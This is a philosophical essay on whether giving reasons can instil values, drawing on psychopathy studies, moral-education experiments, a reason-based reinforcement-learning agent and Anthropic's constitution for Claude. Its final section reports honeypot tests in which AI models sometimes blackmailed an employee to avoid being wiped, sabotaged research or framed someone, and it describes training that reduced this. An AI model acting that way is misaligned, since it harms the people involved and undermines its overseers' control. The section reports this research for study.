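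But the result may have had a simpler cause. *Morality, Risk-Taking and Psychopathic Tendencies* notes that the people Blair studied were in psychiatric hospitals under the legal category of Psychopathic Disorder, and a patient who hopes for release has good reason to condemn everything on the list. In *Can psychopathic offenders discern moral wrongs?*, Aharoni, Sinnott-Armstrong and Kiehl (2012) gave 109 prisoners, and a comparison group outside prison, a forced-choice version of the test in which nobody could do well by calling every act morally wrong. Prisoners' total psychopathy scores did not predict how well they did, but IQ and some components of psychopathy did.

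This test also has a weakness. Because it has a fixed set of right answers, someone can pass by knowing how other people sort the acts, much as the Catholic expert knew Rabbinical law. *Beyond Trolleyology*, a review of research on moral dilemmas, describes a study that tried to separate this knowledge from personal judgment. Researchers asked American online workers either whether they personally found an action acceptable or whether society would. If psychopathic traits affected only people's knowledge of society's standards, the traits should be related to both answers in the same way. The results suggested that people with more of these traits differ both in what they think society accepts and in their own standards.

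### Do psychopaths lack understanding or concern?

Other experiments have found narrow differences in judgment. Young, Koenigs and colleagues (2012) gave 20 prisoners with psychopathy and 25 without it stories in which someone harms another person deliberately, harms them by accident, or tries to harm them and fails. The two groups differed only about accidents, which the psychopathic prisoners found more acceptable. The harm to the victim makes most people hesitate to excuse an accident, and the researchers suggested that it affected the psychopathic prisoners less.

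*Impact of Psychopathy on Moral Judgments about Causing Fear and Physical Harm* argues that standard dilemmas miss psychopathy's effect on moral judgment because people can solve them by applying abstract principles. In its studies, members of the general public judged frightening people and physically hurting them separately. People with more psychopathic traits were more willing to accept causing fear, but their judgments about physical harm were much like everyone else's.

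Results also depend on which people and traits researchers study. *Rational, emotional, or both?* found that the Checklist's four groups of traits were related to moral decisions in contrasting ways, which may explain why studies that use only the total score disagree. An article from the Society for Personality and Social Psychology (SPSP) reports that juvenile offenders show broad abnormalities in moral reasoning that adults with psychopathic traits don't. The adults' reasoning may have matured, or they may have learned what to say.

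People with psychopathy generally seem to know fairly well what others consider wrong. If they fail to understand something, it is probably why harm matters, and that failure is hard to separate from not caring about harm. An internalist can say that this gap keeps their moral judgments from being fully sincere. Whether or not the internalist is right, the manager faces the same difficulty, because an assistant could know all her rules and still lack whatever makes the burn matter.

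Shaun Nichols argued in 2002 that psychopaths threaten moral rationalism because they don't care about others and yet seem to reason as well as people who do. Heidi Maibom replied in *Moral Unreason* (2005) that they reason badly about practical matters, for example by neglecting their own long-term aims and attending too narrowly to what they want at the moment. If she is right, psychopaths don't show that a fully rational learner could be indifferent to others, so they don't refute the formal reading of "presupposes", on which general dispositions of reasoning are enough. But her reply also requires that these failures explain the indifference, and the fact that many imprudent people are kind counts against that.

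### Patients with frontal damage

Adina Roskies thought some neurological patients were a clearer counterexample to internalism, because they had been ordinary moral agents before they were injured. In *Are Ethical Judgments Intrinsically Motivational?* (2003), she discussed people with damage to the ventromedial frontal cortex, the lower middle part of the front of the brain. One of them, known as EVR, was 35 when surgeons removed a tumour there. He later lost his job, his savings and two marriages, although his intelligence remained high and he did well on tests of moral reasoning.

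Antonio Damasio and colleagues had shown five patients with such damage emotionally charged pictures, including scenes of disaster and mutilation. Such pictures make most people sweat slightly, which changes how well their skin conducts electricity. The patients' skin showed almost no change, though it responded normally to a sudden loud noise. Roskies took the missing response to the pictures as a sign that moral considerations no longer motivated the patients. They still used moral words competently and had no apparent reason to lie, so she concluded that they made sincere moral judgments without being motivated by them.

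Each step is open to doubt. Skin conductance measures motivation only indirectly, since someone can be motivated to return a wallet without sweating. The patients' responses were also closer to normal when the experimenters asked them to comment on the pictures. Jeanette Kennett and Cordelia Fine (2008) objected that tests of moral reasoning are about imaginary people. EVR could say what a character in a story ought to do, but this doesn't show that he judged at the time that he himself ought to act differently.

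Comparing EVR with people injured in infancy reveals more about teaching. Steven Anderson and colleagues (1999) described two adults who had suffered similar damage before they were 16 months old. Both had grown up in stable homes, but they lied and stole, showed little remorse and, unlike EVR, did badly on tests of moral reasoning. Bradley Taber-Thomas and colleagues (2014) later found that people injured during childhood were more willing than people injured as adults to approve of harming others for their own benefit. EVR seems to have kept moral knowledge that the two early patients never acquired. These cases are few, but they suggest a child needs certain emotional responses to learn from moral explanations, even if an adult can lose those responses and still repeat what he learned.

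### Attempts to change people with psychopathy

Treatment programmes test the dilemma only indirectly, because few rely on giving reasons. Marnie Rice, Grant Harris and Catherine Cormier (1992) followed men from a Canadian secure hospital for about ten years after intensive group therapy. Of the treated men with psychopathy, 77% committed another violent offence, compared with 55% of similar men who had gone to prison instead. Among men without psychopathy, the rates were 22% for those treated and 39% for those who had gone to prison. The researchers suspected that therapy had taught the psychopathic men to read other people's feelings, a skill they then used to exploit people. But assignment to treatment was not random, and the programme was coercive and at times used drugs such as LSD, so the result may be weak evidence about ordinary therapy.

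A later study by Michael Caldwell and colleagues (2006) was more encouraging. It compared 56 young offenders with strong psychopathic traits in an intensive Wisconsin programme with 85 similar offenders in ordinary juvenile institutions. Those in ordinary institutions were more than twice as likely to commit a violent offence within two years. The Wisconsin staff rewarded good behaviour at short intervals and tried to avoid cycles of defiance and punishment. The young men may have become less violent without coming to care about anybody, just as the assistant might pull heaters from the shelf for a bonus.

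Harma Meffert and colleagues (2013) found a hint that some people with psychopathy can respond to others but usually don't. They showed films of hands caressing, hurting or pushing away other hands to 18 offenders with psychopathy and 26 other men. When the men simply watched, the offenders had less activity than the others in brain areas that are also active when a person is touched or feels pain. When the researchers asked them to feel with the people in the films, most of this difference disappeared. If the assistant were like these offenders, telling it to watch the buyer's face might do more than giving it another premise. But brain activity of this kind isn't concern, and the response may have lasted only while the offenders were following the instruction.

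### Haidt on intuition and reasoning

Most people care about strangers to some extent, but psychologists disagree about how much argument can change even these people's moral judgments. Jonathan Haidt proposed the social intuitionist model in *The Emotional Dog and Its Rational Tail* (2001). In this model, a moral judgment usually starts as an intuition, a quick sense that something is right or wrong, and people then reason to defend it. They rarely argue themselves out of an intuition in private, and they influence each other mostly when one person's words trigger a new intuition in someone else.

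Haidt and two colleagues had told about thirty students a story in which a brother and sister, Julie and Mark, sleep together once, use two kinds of contraception, keep it secret and feel closer afterwards. Most students condemned this and gave reasons, such as the risk of an abnormal child. The interviewer pointed out that these reasons did not apply to the story. Many students then ran out of reasons but still thought it was wrong, a reaction the researchers called moral dumbfounding.

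Edward Royzman and colleagues (2015) found that many people don't believe the story's claim that sex between the siblings does no harm. They suspect it would do harm in the end, so they have a reason for condemning it. Cillian McHugh and colleagues (2017) nevertheless observed dumbfounding again in new experiments. Even if dumbfounding is common, it shows only that people can keep a judgment after losing an argument for it. Someone may have reasoned their way to the judgment years earlier and forgotten the argument, just as most people who know that the earth goes round the sun couldn't prove it.

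Joseph Paxton, Leo Ungar and Joshua Greene (2012) gave people either a strong or a weak argument in defence of Julie and Mark. The strong argument was that disgust at incest evolved to prevent unhealthy children, which contraception also prevents. People were more accepting of the act after the strong argument than after the weak one, provided they had a couple of minutes to think. So reasoning sometimes changes an intuitive judgment, at least about a story.

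In Haidt's model, the manager's justification, "It will burn the buyer," can still work if it makes the assistant see the sale as cruel. The assistant would need to be capable of that intuition, but wouldn't need to have had it already.

### Teaching the ethics of eating meat

The behavior of moral philosophers might suggest that argument has little effect on conduct. Eric Schwitzgebel and Joshua Rust found that ethics professors were no better than other professors at giving to charity, answering students' emails or staying in touch with their mothers. The ethicists were much more likely to say that eating meat is wrong, but reported eating it about as often.

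Schwitzgebel therefore expected a class on meat to have no measurable effect on what students ate, while his colleagues Cokelet and Singer expected an effect. To test this, Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer (2020, *Do ethics classes influence student behavior?*) divided 1,332 students in four philosophy courses at the University of California, Riverside, into two groups. One group read an article in which James Rachels argues that the pleasure of eating meat can't justify the suffering of factory-farmed animals, discussed it in a fifty-minute class, and could also watch a short film. The other group did the same with material on giving to charity. The researchers later obtained 13,642 receipts from the campus cards of 495 students, who didn't know that anyone would look at the receipts.

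Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer (2021), in *Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics*, repeated the experiment with 730 students, about half of whom saw the film in class. This time they had receipts for only 113 of the students, and compared them with those of 226 students who weren't taking the courses. The table gives the share of purchases costing at least $4.99 that contained meat.

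| Group | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| First study, meat ethics | 52% | 45% |
| First study, charity | 52% | 52% |
| Second study, meat ethics with film | 51% | 37% |
| Second study, meat ethics without film | 50% | 47% |
| Second study, not in the courses | 52% | 53% |

In the first study, students who had discussed meat made about one-eighth fewer meat purchases. The researchers found only one student who clearly seemed to have become a vegetarian, so the drop came mostly from many students eating slightly less meat. It lasted at least several weeks. The researchers also sent students vouchers for a campus restaurant. The groups didn't differ in their meat purchases there, but only a third of the students used the vouchers.

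Vegetarians taught all the meat classes in the first study, so students might have been copying them. In the second study, most of the teachers ate meat, and among their students the share of all purchases containing meat still fell from 28% to 23%. Without the film, it fell from 30% to 25%, but this drop was only just statistically significant, and it was not significant for larger purchases alone. Reading and discussion probably have some effect on their own, but this evidence is weak.

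Even if they do, the argument may not be the cause. In the first study, 43% of students who had discussed meat agreed that eating factory-farmed animals is unethical, compared with 29% of the others. But students' opinions were only weakly correlated with what they bought (−0.13). Some may have decided to act on a belief they already had, and others may have found ham less appetising. Classmates probably mattered too. At the end of each class in the second study, students could anonymously pledge to avoid factory-farmed meat for a day. The share who did so ranged from 5% to 79% across classes, and one teacher reported that a student had stood up and announced that they would pledge. According to Scientific American, Schwitzgebel suspected after the first study that social influence had mattered most and rational argument least, while his co-authors thought reason might have played a larger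 part.

Other studies of meat had mixed results. Andrew Jalil and colleagues taught economics students about the effects of meat on the climate and on health. Schwitzgebel and colleagues report that the students' meat purchases fell from about 58% to 54%, then drifted back up over the year. *Educational Presentations Reduce Meat Consumption Across Two Universities* (Hankins, Balhatchet and colleagues, 2025) reports a longer follow-up, which found a fall of 5.6 percentage points that lasted three years. Because the lesson also covered the students' own health, they may have bought less meat for their own benefit.

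Hankins and colleagues ran two small experiments. In Edinburgh, 16 of 22 people who had watched a film about farming and the environment used a free voucher on a meatless meal, compared with 5 of 17 who had watched a film about energy. In Cambridge, about a fifth of those who watched a film about food and the environment or food and ethics chose a vegan dinner, while nobody in the comparison group did. Each experiment measured only a single meal, and the first had attracted people with an advertisement about sustainability. Mathur, Peacock and colleagues (2021) found in *Effectiveness of a theory-informed documentary to reduce consumption of meat* that a documentary greatly changed what people intended to eat but not what they ate.

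The most careful studies tend to find small effects. *Meaningfully reducing meat consumption is an unsolved problem* pooled 41 randomised studies that measured actual consumption at least a day after the treatment began. The average effect was 0.07 standard deviations, a small fraction of the ordinary variation between people. Adding 22 studies that narrowly missed its standards raised the average to 0.2. Reinstein, Capitán and Jan (2025), in *Evaluation Summary and Metrics*, report that two expert reviewers were mostly critical of this analysis and wanted a more systematic approach. The pool also included menu changes and health advice, so its average doesn't measure the effect of moral argument alone. But it is a reason to expect a smaller effect elsewhere than at Riverside.

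### Arguments for giving to charity

Experiments on charity make it easier to isolate an argument's effect, because participants can read a text and then decide how much of a possible bonus to give away. Early results conflicted. Lindauer, Mayorga and colleagues (2020), in *Comparing the effect of rational and emotional appeals on donation behavior*, found that a philosophical argument persuaded people to donate, and that its effect didn't differ significantly from that of a picture of a child in need. Schwitzgebel, McVey and May (2022), in *Engaging Charitable Giving*, compared arguments with stories in four experiments. In one, people gave more after reading about Mamtha, a girl whose family was rescued from slavery in a sand mine with a charity's help. People who read an argument did not give more, and adding the argument to the story made no apparent difference.

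Perhaps the arguments were not good enough. Schwitzgebel and the psychologist Fiery Cushman held a contest to find a better one, which Schwitzgebel describes in Nautilus' *This philosophical argument convinced people to give more to charity*. Entries had to be fairly dry and couldn't depend heavily on stories or emotion. They received about a hundred, half of them from philosophers, psychologists and experimental economists.

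The resulting paper, by Kirstan Brodie, Schwitzgebel, Jason Nemirow and Cushman, is *Philosophical arguments can boost charitable giving*. In its first study, 2,161 people read either one of five promising arguments or an unrelated text. Out of a possible $10, those who read an argument gave about $1 more than those who didn't. In the second study, 8,982 people each read one of 90 arguments, and the arguments that raised more money tended to mention children or the specific good a donation would do. Both features draw the reader's attention to somebody who would benefit, much as parents draw a child's attention to the person he has hurt. So a philosophical argument can raise donations without telling a story, but it seems to work better when it gives readers someone to care about.

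Law (2026) instead compares unusually altruistic people, including some who had donated an organ to a stranger, with otherwise similar people. The results suggest that empathy and reasoning may work together to reduce people's bias towards those close to them. This comparison can't show whether reasoning widened the altruists' concern, or whether people who already cared about strangers had more occasion to reason about how to help them.

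### How the drowning child works

Peter Singer's essay *Famine, Affluence, and Morality* (1972) contains the best-known argument of this kind. Singer imagines walking past a shallow pond in which a child is drowning. Wading in to save the child would muddy Singer's clothes, but nearly every reader agrees that he ought to do it. He explains this with a principle: if we can prevent something very bad without sacrificing anything morally significant, we ought to do it. The principle applies regardless of distance, so it also covers a child far away who will die unless somebody pays for food or medicine. A reader who would ruin her clothes to save the drowning child should therefore be willing to give what the clothes cost to save the distant one.

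Singer and Matthew Lindauer wrote the contest's winning entry, which has a similar structure. They explain that a $25 donation can prevent a child in a poor country from going blind, and ask how much readers would pay to save their own child's sight. Most readers would pay thousands of times as much if they could. Singer and Lindauer conclude that another child's suffering must matter at least a thousandth as much as that of the reader's own child.

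Both arguments rely on the reader extending a concern she already has. Schwitzgebel (2025) contrasts this with the Golden Rule, which involves imagining oneself in someone else's place. Nagel's question "How would you like it if someone did that to you?" belongs with the Golden Rule, because it starts from self-concern. Singer's argument starts from concern for another person, so it resembles Williams's suggestion that the amoralist could extend his sympathy for his mother.

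Consistency alone doesn't determine whether a reader will give. Someone who notices that she would save the child in the pond but not the one abroad can become consistent by helping both or by helping neither. She can also look for a relevant difference between the cases. Perhaps only she can reach the pond, while millions could pay for the medicine, or perhaps she has to ruin her clothes only once, while the appeals from abroad keep coming. Most readers care too much about the nearby child to consider letting that child drown. If they find no relevant difference, they feel pressure to give. Lindauer and colleagues also tried to weaken the appeal to distance by suggesting that evolution gave us a stronger response to nearby victims, and that this doesn't make those victims matter more.

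Readers can also resist the conclusion. In the first study at Riverside, students who had discussed Singer's case against luxuries were less likely than the other group to say they planned to avoid spending heavily on them. The researchers thought the argument might have backfired or given students a clearer idea of how much they would have to give up.

The indifferent assistant could follow every step of Singer's argument. It would agree that the two children are alike in the relevant ways and then report that it has no reason to save either.

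### Why ordinary adults can't test the strong reading

In the experiments with students and donors, people who had some concern for animals or children did slightly more for them after hearing an argument. This fits the weak reading well, but a defender of the strong reading would have predicted it too. The defender could say that the students already thought suffering was bad, and that Rachels only gave them new information about how to act on that value by telling them where their food came from.

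Whether the students acquired a value depends partly on how one describes the change. Most of them presumably already held that animals shouldn't suffer needlessly. Fewer held that a chicken's suffering matters more than a pleasant lunch, and some who came to hold this may have changed what they valued as well as what they believed. Either way, the strong reading predicts failure only for learners who lack the value completely. A study of ordinary adults contains hardly any such people, so recruiting more students wouldn't help test that prediction.

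A real test would start with people who showed no concern for strangers. Researchers would give a justification to some of them, chosen at random, and give the rest the same facts without the justification. Months later, they would find out who looked after strangers when nobody was watching. Prisoners with psychopathy are the obvious candidates, but they may also differ in how they pay attention and in how much they care about their own futures. If the justification failed, it would be hard to tell whether their lack of concern or one of these other differences was the reason.

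A success could be just as hard to interpret. If a few prisoners came to care, a defender of the strong reading could say they must have cared a little all along, and might cite the offenders whose brains responded to the films when someone asked them to empathise. He would have to define "not caring" before the experiment, or no result could count against his view.

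## How can a machine learn from a stated reason, and what must be built in first?

It is harder to argue that a simple machine must have cared a little all along than to argue this about a prisoner, because the machine's designers can list everything it started with. So suppose the indifferent assistant is a machine, and the manager tells it, "Don't sell the heater, because it will burn the buyer."

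### Evidence, input and training

The assistant can treat her sentence as evidence about what she values. Her reason makes it unlikely that she merely dislikes the brand, and the assistant can now predict that she would also want the kettle with the frayed cord off the shelf. Tan, Carroll and colleagues argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) that a system that knows only what people prefer, and not why, is unlikely to extend their preferences to new cases in ways they would endorse. But the assistant has only learned something about the manager. Whether it acts on this depends on what else its designers gave it, such as a rule to do what she wants.

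The assistant can also use the reason as an input when it chooses. The fact that the heater will burn someone then counts against the sale.

Finally, someone can train the assistant on the sentence, as some developers now train language models on explanations. Training adjusts the numbers inside a system so that its outputs score better on some measure, such as how well it predicts the next word. An optimisation procedure makes these adjustments even if the reason is terrible or the system doesn't find it good.

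Using the reason as an input is the only use of it that resembles being persuaded, because the assistant then takes the burn into account when it decides. Training could produce a system that later uses burns as inputs, but the training itself would not persuade the system of anything.

### What this does to the dilemma

The dilemma's first premise is that a justification moves a learner only through what the learner already cares about. This is plausible for a machine that treats the manager's words as evidence. If the machine cares only about its job, it will use her words only to learn how to do that job. A machine that uses the burn as an input needs some mechanism that gives the burn weight, though that mechanism may not have been built specifically for burns.

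If "moves" just means "changes", training is a counterexample to the premise. Training can change an assistant without relying on anything it cares about, so an assistant with no concern for strangers could in principle acquire that concern, and the manager's sentence could be part of the cause.

It is less clear that the assistant would have *learned* the value from her justification. Training, unlike an electrical fault, can depend on the content of the reason. If training on sentences about burns makes a system sensitive to burns, and training on sentences about lawsuits makes it sensitive to lawsuits, the reason helps explain the result. But the assistant may only have learned to produce the word "burn" when it refuses a sale. The procedure is also more like drill than argument, because it works on bad reasons as well as good ones.

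Somebody also has to choose the sentences and the measure, so the value has to be available to the teacher before training starts. This is no more circular than a mother teaching her son the kindness she already has.

### An agent with a store of reasons

*Acting for the Right Reasons* (Baum, Dargasz and colleagues, 2024) describes a machine that uses reasons as inputs. It is a reinforcement learner, which means it learns by trial and error to earn reward. In the paper's example, the machine moves around a grid and must carry a package from the north shore to the south shore, across a narrow bridge, as fast as possible. People wander about and sometimes fall into the water, where they drown after a while unless the machine pulls them out. If the machine steps onto an occupied square of the bridge, it pushes the person there into the water.

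The designers add a store of rules that each link a fact to a type of action, with the fact serving as the reason for the action. One rule might be "If someone is drowning, rescue them", and another "If someone is on the bridge, wait". The philosopher John Horty, whose logic the design uses, calls such rules defaults because they hold unless something overrides them. One rule can also rank above another.

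In Horty's logic, a rule is binding if it meets three conditions:

- The facts trigger it. For example, someone really is drowning.
- Its conclusion doesn't contradict what follows from the facts and the rules the agent has accepted.
- No higher-ranked rule that the facts also trigger has a conclusion incompatible with it.

Whether a rule meets these conditions can depend on which other rules the agent accepts. Horty therefore looks for a set that contains exactly the rules that are binding if the agent accepts that set. He calls such a set a proper scenario. It represents what an ideal reasoner could accept, and sometimes there is more than one.

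The agent then uses a shield, which filters its possible next moves. For each rule in the scenario, the design specifies which moves would begin to carry it out. The shield allows only moves that comply with all the rules, and the agent chooses among them.

A "moral judge", which can be a person or a program, watches what the agent does. If the agent does something impermissible, the judge tells it what it should have done and why. Baum and colleagues point out that people naturally criticise each other this way.

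### The package and the drowning person

The agent's store of rules is empty at first. Suppose someone falls into the water while the agent is carrying its package. The agent receives the fact that someone is drowning but has no rule about drowning, so it derives no obligation, the shield blocks nothing, and the agent continues with the delivery. The judge then tells the agent that it should have rescued the person because they were drowning, and the agent adds this as a rule.

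The next time someone falls in, that fact triggers the rule, and nothing conflicts with the rule. The shield blocks every move that wouldn't begin a rescue, including the next step of the delivery if it leads the wrong way. The agent interrupts its task, even though its reward includes nothing for saving people.

Baum and colleagues work through a harder example, in which somebody is standing on the bridge between the agent and the drowning person. Suppose the store contains both rules but doesn't rank them. The agent has to step south onto the bridge to begin a rescue, but has to stay off it to wait, so it adds to its information that it can't do both. The logic then yields two proper scenarios, one with each rule, and the agent picks one at random.

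If the agent picks waiting, the shield blocks the step south and allows everything else. Suppose the agent stands still, and the judge says that it should have rescued the person because they were drowning. The agent already has this rule, so it only moves rescue above the waiting rule in its ranking. When the same conflict comes up again, the rescue rule takes priority and the shield allows only the step south, even though the person on the bridge may end up in the water.

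Dargasz (2025) built and tested a version of this agent in *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*. After training and 100 episodes of feedback from a programmed judge, the agent delivered its package in all 1,000 test episodes. Somebody ended up in the water in 631 of them, and the agent rescued them every time. It pushed people off the bridge 44 times, and its two obligations also conflicted in 44 episodes.

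### Where the caring sits

Before the first correction, the agent in the original design had no goal or rule about drowning people. Afterwards, it interrupted its work to save them. If doing so is enough to count as having a value, the strong reading is false, because a stated reason gave the agent a new value.

But the agent's reward for its task hasn't changed. If an engineer switched off the shield, the agent could go back to ignoring drowning people, even with the rule about rescuing them still in its store. Adding a rule to obey the store wouldn't help, for the reason Carroll's regress illustrates. The rules affect what the agent does because the designers decided to limit it to moves the shield allows. If anything in this machine takes the place of caring, it is that decision, which the designers made before the judge had taught the agent anything. Dargasz writes of an "enforced willingness"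 to act on moral obligations, and says that artificial agents lack genuine motives in the human sense.

The designers also decide which facts can be reasons. The agent receives a label when someone is drowning or on the bridge. If it has no label for a person shivering on the shore, the judge can't teach it that shivering is a reason to help.

What counts as a rescue must also be settled. The original design takes this as given, but Dargasz trained a separate network that earned a reward when everyone was out of the water. The judge expected the agent to save whoever had fallen in first, but the network learned to go to the nearest person. The judge also thought the agent should stay off the bridge while anyone was on it, but training had penalised only actual pushes, so the agent walked onto the bridge. In both cases the agent had learned the judge's reasons but not what the judge meant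 by acting on them.

Before the judge gave any feedback, the designers of this version had rewarded one of its networks for rescues, but that network only gave the agent a skill. Until the rule was in the store, the agent didn't use that skill when someone fell in, just as a trained lifeguard might watch a swimmer drown. The rewards therefore didn't give the agent a concern for drowning people from the start, though a defender of the strong reading might say they did.

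Apart from the shield, the most important built-in feature is the agent's trust in the judge. The agent doesn't assess whether drowning is a good reason for a rescue. If the judge told it to push people *because* they were on the bridge, and pushing was among its types of action, it would store that rule just as readily. It acts on a reason as a persuaded person would, but it acquires the reason by taking the judge's word for it, like an assistant that believes the burn matters because the manager says so.

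So the agent needs no earlier concern related to drowning, contrary to the weak reading. It needs only general dispositions, which is consistent with the formal reading. But these are dispositions to accept corrections and obey the store, which are very different from Korsgaard's idea of practical reason.

A justification still has an advantage over an order, even for such an obedient learner, because the assistant can base its rule on the danger of burning. But if the manager says "because it's on the recall list", the assistant will keep selling the kettle until someone recalls it.

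### When the order of reasons should change

*Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents* (Knoks and Slavkovik, August 2026) proposes standards for judging moral agents trained by reinforcement learning. Metanormative theory studies the basic concepts that moral judgments share with other judgments about what one ought to do or believe. It distinguishes overall verdicts, such as "You must save the child", from the considerations that contribute to them, such as "The child is drowning" and "You promised to meet a friend". Knoks and Slavkovik favour machines that can explain their verdicts by such considerations. A single moral reward is poorly suited to this because it combines everything into one number, whereas promises and injuries seem to be different kinds of reason.

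By this standard, the agent with a store of reasons does well, although Knoks and Slavkovik don't discuss it. The agent can trace a rescue to the fact that someone was drowning and to the ranking that put this reason first. *Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE* (2026) describes a later design that also builds on Horty's logic, and claims the same advantage for it, that its inferences are themselves justifications people can inspect. The manager could then find out whether an assistant had pulled a heater because of the burn or because of a lawsuit.

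Knoks and Slavkovik also say that a fitting response gets something right that the right action alone may miss. Someone who gives to Doctors Without Borders because people are dying responds fittingly, but someone who gives the same amount to look good doesn't. The agent on the grid does better than the second donor, since the fact that someone is drowning triggers the rescue. But when it waits at the bridge, it is still looking for the best permitted way to deliver its package, and it follows the rules without any opinion about them.

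Their criticism of a different machine, which ranks its values in a fixed order, is more damaging. They object that the relative importance of moral considerations varies from case to case. A drowning child matters more than a promise to meet a friend for dinner, but in another situation a promise might matter more than a child's welfare. The ranking in the store has the same fault. Once rescue is ranked above waiting, it takes priority whenever the two conflict, even if the person in the water is a strong swimmer who could easily hold on until the bridge is clear.

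A sensible judge would want to correct this by telling the agent that it should have waited this time. But the agent's labels are the same in both cases, so it would now have to rank each rule above the other. Baum and colleagues leave inconsistent feedback for later work, but here the judge is consistent and the labels are too crude. The designers could add a label for people who can hold on, but they would have to think of it beforehand.

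Dargasz compared the agent that had a store of reasons with one that learned from a combined reward for deliveries, rescues and not pushing people. In a test with a fixed drowning time, the second agent waited for the bridge to clear and then saved everyone without pushing anybody. Dargasz thinks it had learned how long people took to drown in that simulation, and warns that such lessons may not carry over to other situations. The worry is reasonable, because another agent of this kind, trained with the left bridge blocked, made only 477 of 1,000 deliveries and often pushed people into the water when the right bridge was blocked instead. Still, anyone who knew there was time would have waited, and the agent with the store of reasons couldn't use that knowledge. Dargasz accepts that such an agent should in principle be able to take likely consequences into account.

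### The reasons behind preferences

AI researchers often treat human values as preferences and represent them by a number for each outcome. Tan and colleagues object that people construct their preferences from values and reasons. A preference only ranks one option above another. Two shopkeepers might both prefer to stock the safer heater, one because she worries about burned hands and the other because it sells better. They will disagree once a dangerous heater becomes popular, but no one could predict this from their earlier choices alone.

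To capture this, Tan and colleagues suggest modelling human decisions in three steps. A person evaluates the options by several standards, such as safety and cost, then works out how far she can trade one standard against another in this situation, and then decides. Sometimes she can't compare the standards, so she has no complete ranking of the options. Standard decision theory has no account of which preferences are acceptable. If Tan and colleagues are right, the manager who gives her reason tells the assistant something it might never learn from a long record of her choices.

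They add that many values aren't features a machine can simply observe. To tell whether an action was helpful, it has to work out what someone was trying to do and whether the action brought them closer to it. Designers can easily label "drowning" on a grid, but "took advantage of a customer who was too embarrassed to ask" would be much harder to label.

Even if a machine could reason about such things, people would need a way to tell whether it was reasoning well. Tan and colleagues admit that without formal theories of reasoning about values, the only general way to do this is to compare the machine's conclusions with human judgments, which are often mistaken. Parts of such a theory exist, such as logics of obligation and methods for working out which arguments are acceptable, given which arguments attack which others. But researchers still have to combine these with machine learning, and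 Tan and colleagues accept that people will also have to test the theories against their own judgments.

Horty's logic can show that a rescue follows from the stored rules, but not that those rules are good. Baum and colleagues distinguish between an action supported by the agent's own reasons and one supported by all the reasons that actually exist. If the assistant's top rule were "If stock is low, sell whatever is left", the assistant could derive the sale of the faulty heater without making a logical error.

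Dargasz says that nobody could conclusively settle which reasoning is sound without access to the moral truth, so the quality of the agent's reasoning depends on the judge. She suggests that ethicists could help with the feedback, and that designers could begin with some reasons that many moral theories support. The judge would need to know that burns count against a sale but wouldn't need to care about buyers, so someone as detached as the Catholic expert on Rabbinical law could teach the assistant to spare them.

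## Do language models trained on reasons acquire values they lacked?

The agent on the grid began with an empty store of reasons, so anyone could check which ones it had learned. A large language model is harder to examine because its developers start with pretraining, in which it learns to predict the next word in an enormous collection of human writing, including sermons, court judgments, novels and advice to parents. By the time a developer gives the model a reason not to burn strangers, it has already processed many versions of that reason. If its behaviour then improves, it may have acquired a new value, or it may only have begun to act on something it picked up in pretraining.

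### Explanations and orders in Claude's constitution

Anthropic trains its Claude models on a document it calls a constitution, which describes the character it wants them to have. The 2022 version had fewer than 350 words, according to *Living constitutions* (2026), and the January 2026 version has more than eighty pages. In the later version, Anthropic writes that it has tried to explain its reasoning "rather than simply issue directives", and hopes that Claude will understand the reasoning and ideally agree with it.

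One reason for this approach is that models seem to draw broad lessons from narrow rules. Suppose Anthropic taught Claude always to recommend professional help when someone talks about their feelings, even when this wouldn't help. Claude might learn that it is the kind of entity that cares more about covering itself than about people, and behave accordingly elsewhere. Anthropic also thinks that imposed values are likely to be brittle, because we can rationalise them away under pressure. In its announcement, *Claude’s new constitution*, Anthropic predicts that thorough explanations will make training more likely to cultivate good values.

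But Anthropic doesn't rely on explanation for everything. It asks Claude not to undermine legitimate human oversight and explains at length why, but it also asks Claude to respect this oversight even if Claude rejects the explanation and the values behind it. Anthropic worries that training might leave Claude with bad values, and a model with bad values may not find the explanation convincing. The manager takes the same precaution when she gives an order along with her reason, so that an assistant who doesn't care about the burn still won't sell the heater. Anthropic can take this precaution simply because a justification might fail, without accepting the dilemma's first premise, that a justification moves a learner only through what it already cares about.

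Anthropic also asks Claude models for feedback on the document and wants to know if they disagree with it. Their agreement would be weak evidence that the reasons had persuaded them, because Anthropic trains them on the document. The parents of the boy who examined his family's rules at fifteen had a similar influence on his verdict.

### Right actions with and without reasons

Kutasov and colleagues studied situations in which earlier Claude models had sometimes behaved very badly. In one, an AI that works with a company's email learns that an employee called Kyle is about to wipe it, and that he is having an affair, which it could use to blackmail him. Researchers call such tests honeypots because they tempt a model to misbehave. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved an average of 22% of the time across three honeypots, which involved blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

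Anthropic's safety training at the time consisted almost entirely of chat conversations, where the model talks but doesn't act. Kutasov and colleagues think that in situations this training didn't cover, the model relied on what it had learned in pretraining about how AIs behave, much of it presumably from science fiction. They found that the model misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, as if training had improved the Claude character more than others.

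The researchers first tried the obvious remedy of training on examples of the right action. They had Claude generate situations much like the honeypots and kept about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant resisted the temptation. Training on these transcripts, about 30 million tokens (words or pieces of words) in total, reduced misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%.

The researchers then changed how Claude wrote the examples. They gave it extra instructions, for instance to think carefully about the role of AI agents and to oppose deception, and deleted these before training so that the learner saw only the responses. In the new examples, the assistant still did the right thing every time, but it discussed its ethical obligations more often. Training on examples written with the best version of these instructions reduced the learner's misbehaviour to about 3%.

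Another set of examples concerned users' dilemmas rather than the AI's. In one, the head of cybersecurity for a power grid asks whether automatic defences should be allowed to disrupt more of the network before a human approves. The assistant declines to name a threshold and suggests first finding out why an automatic response in 2019 cut off 47,000 customers. Training on only 3 million tokens of such advice worked as well as training on about 85 million tokens of the examples with ethical reasoning. The advice also produced the best overall result on a broader test of misbehaviour. That result matters more, because training on examples that closely resemble a test can improve the score without improving much else.

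| Additional training | Misbehaviour in the honeypots |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Right actions, 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Right actions with ethical reasoning, about 30 million tokens | about 3% |
| Right actions with ethical reasoning, about 85 million tokens | about 1% |
| Advice on users' dilemmas, 3 million tokens | about 1% |
| Advice without the final rewrite | 19% |

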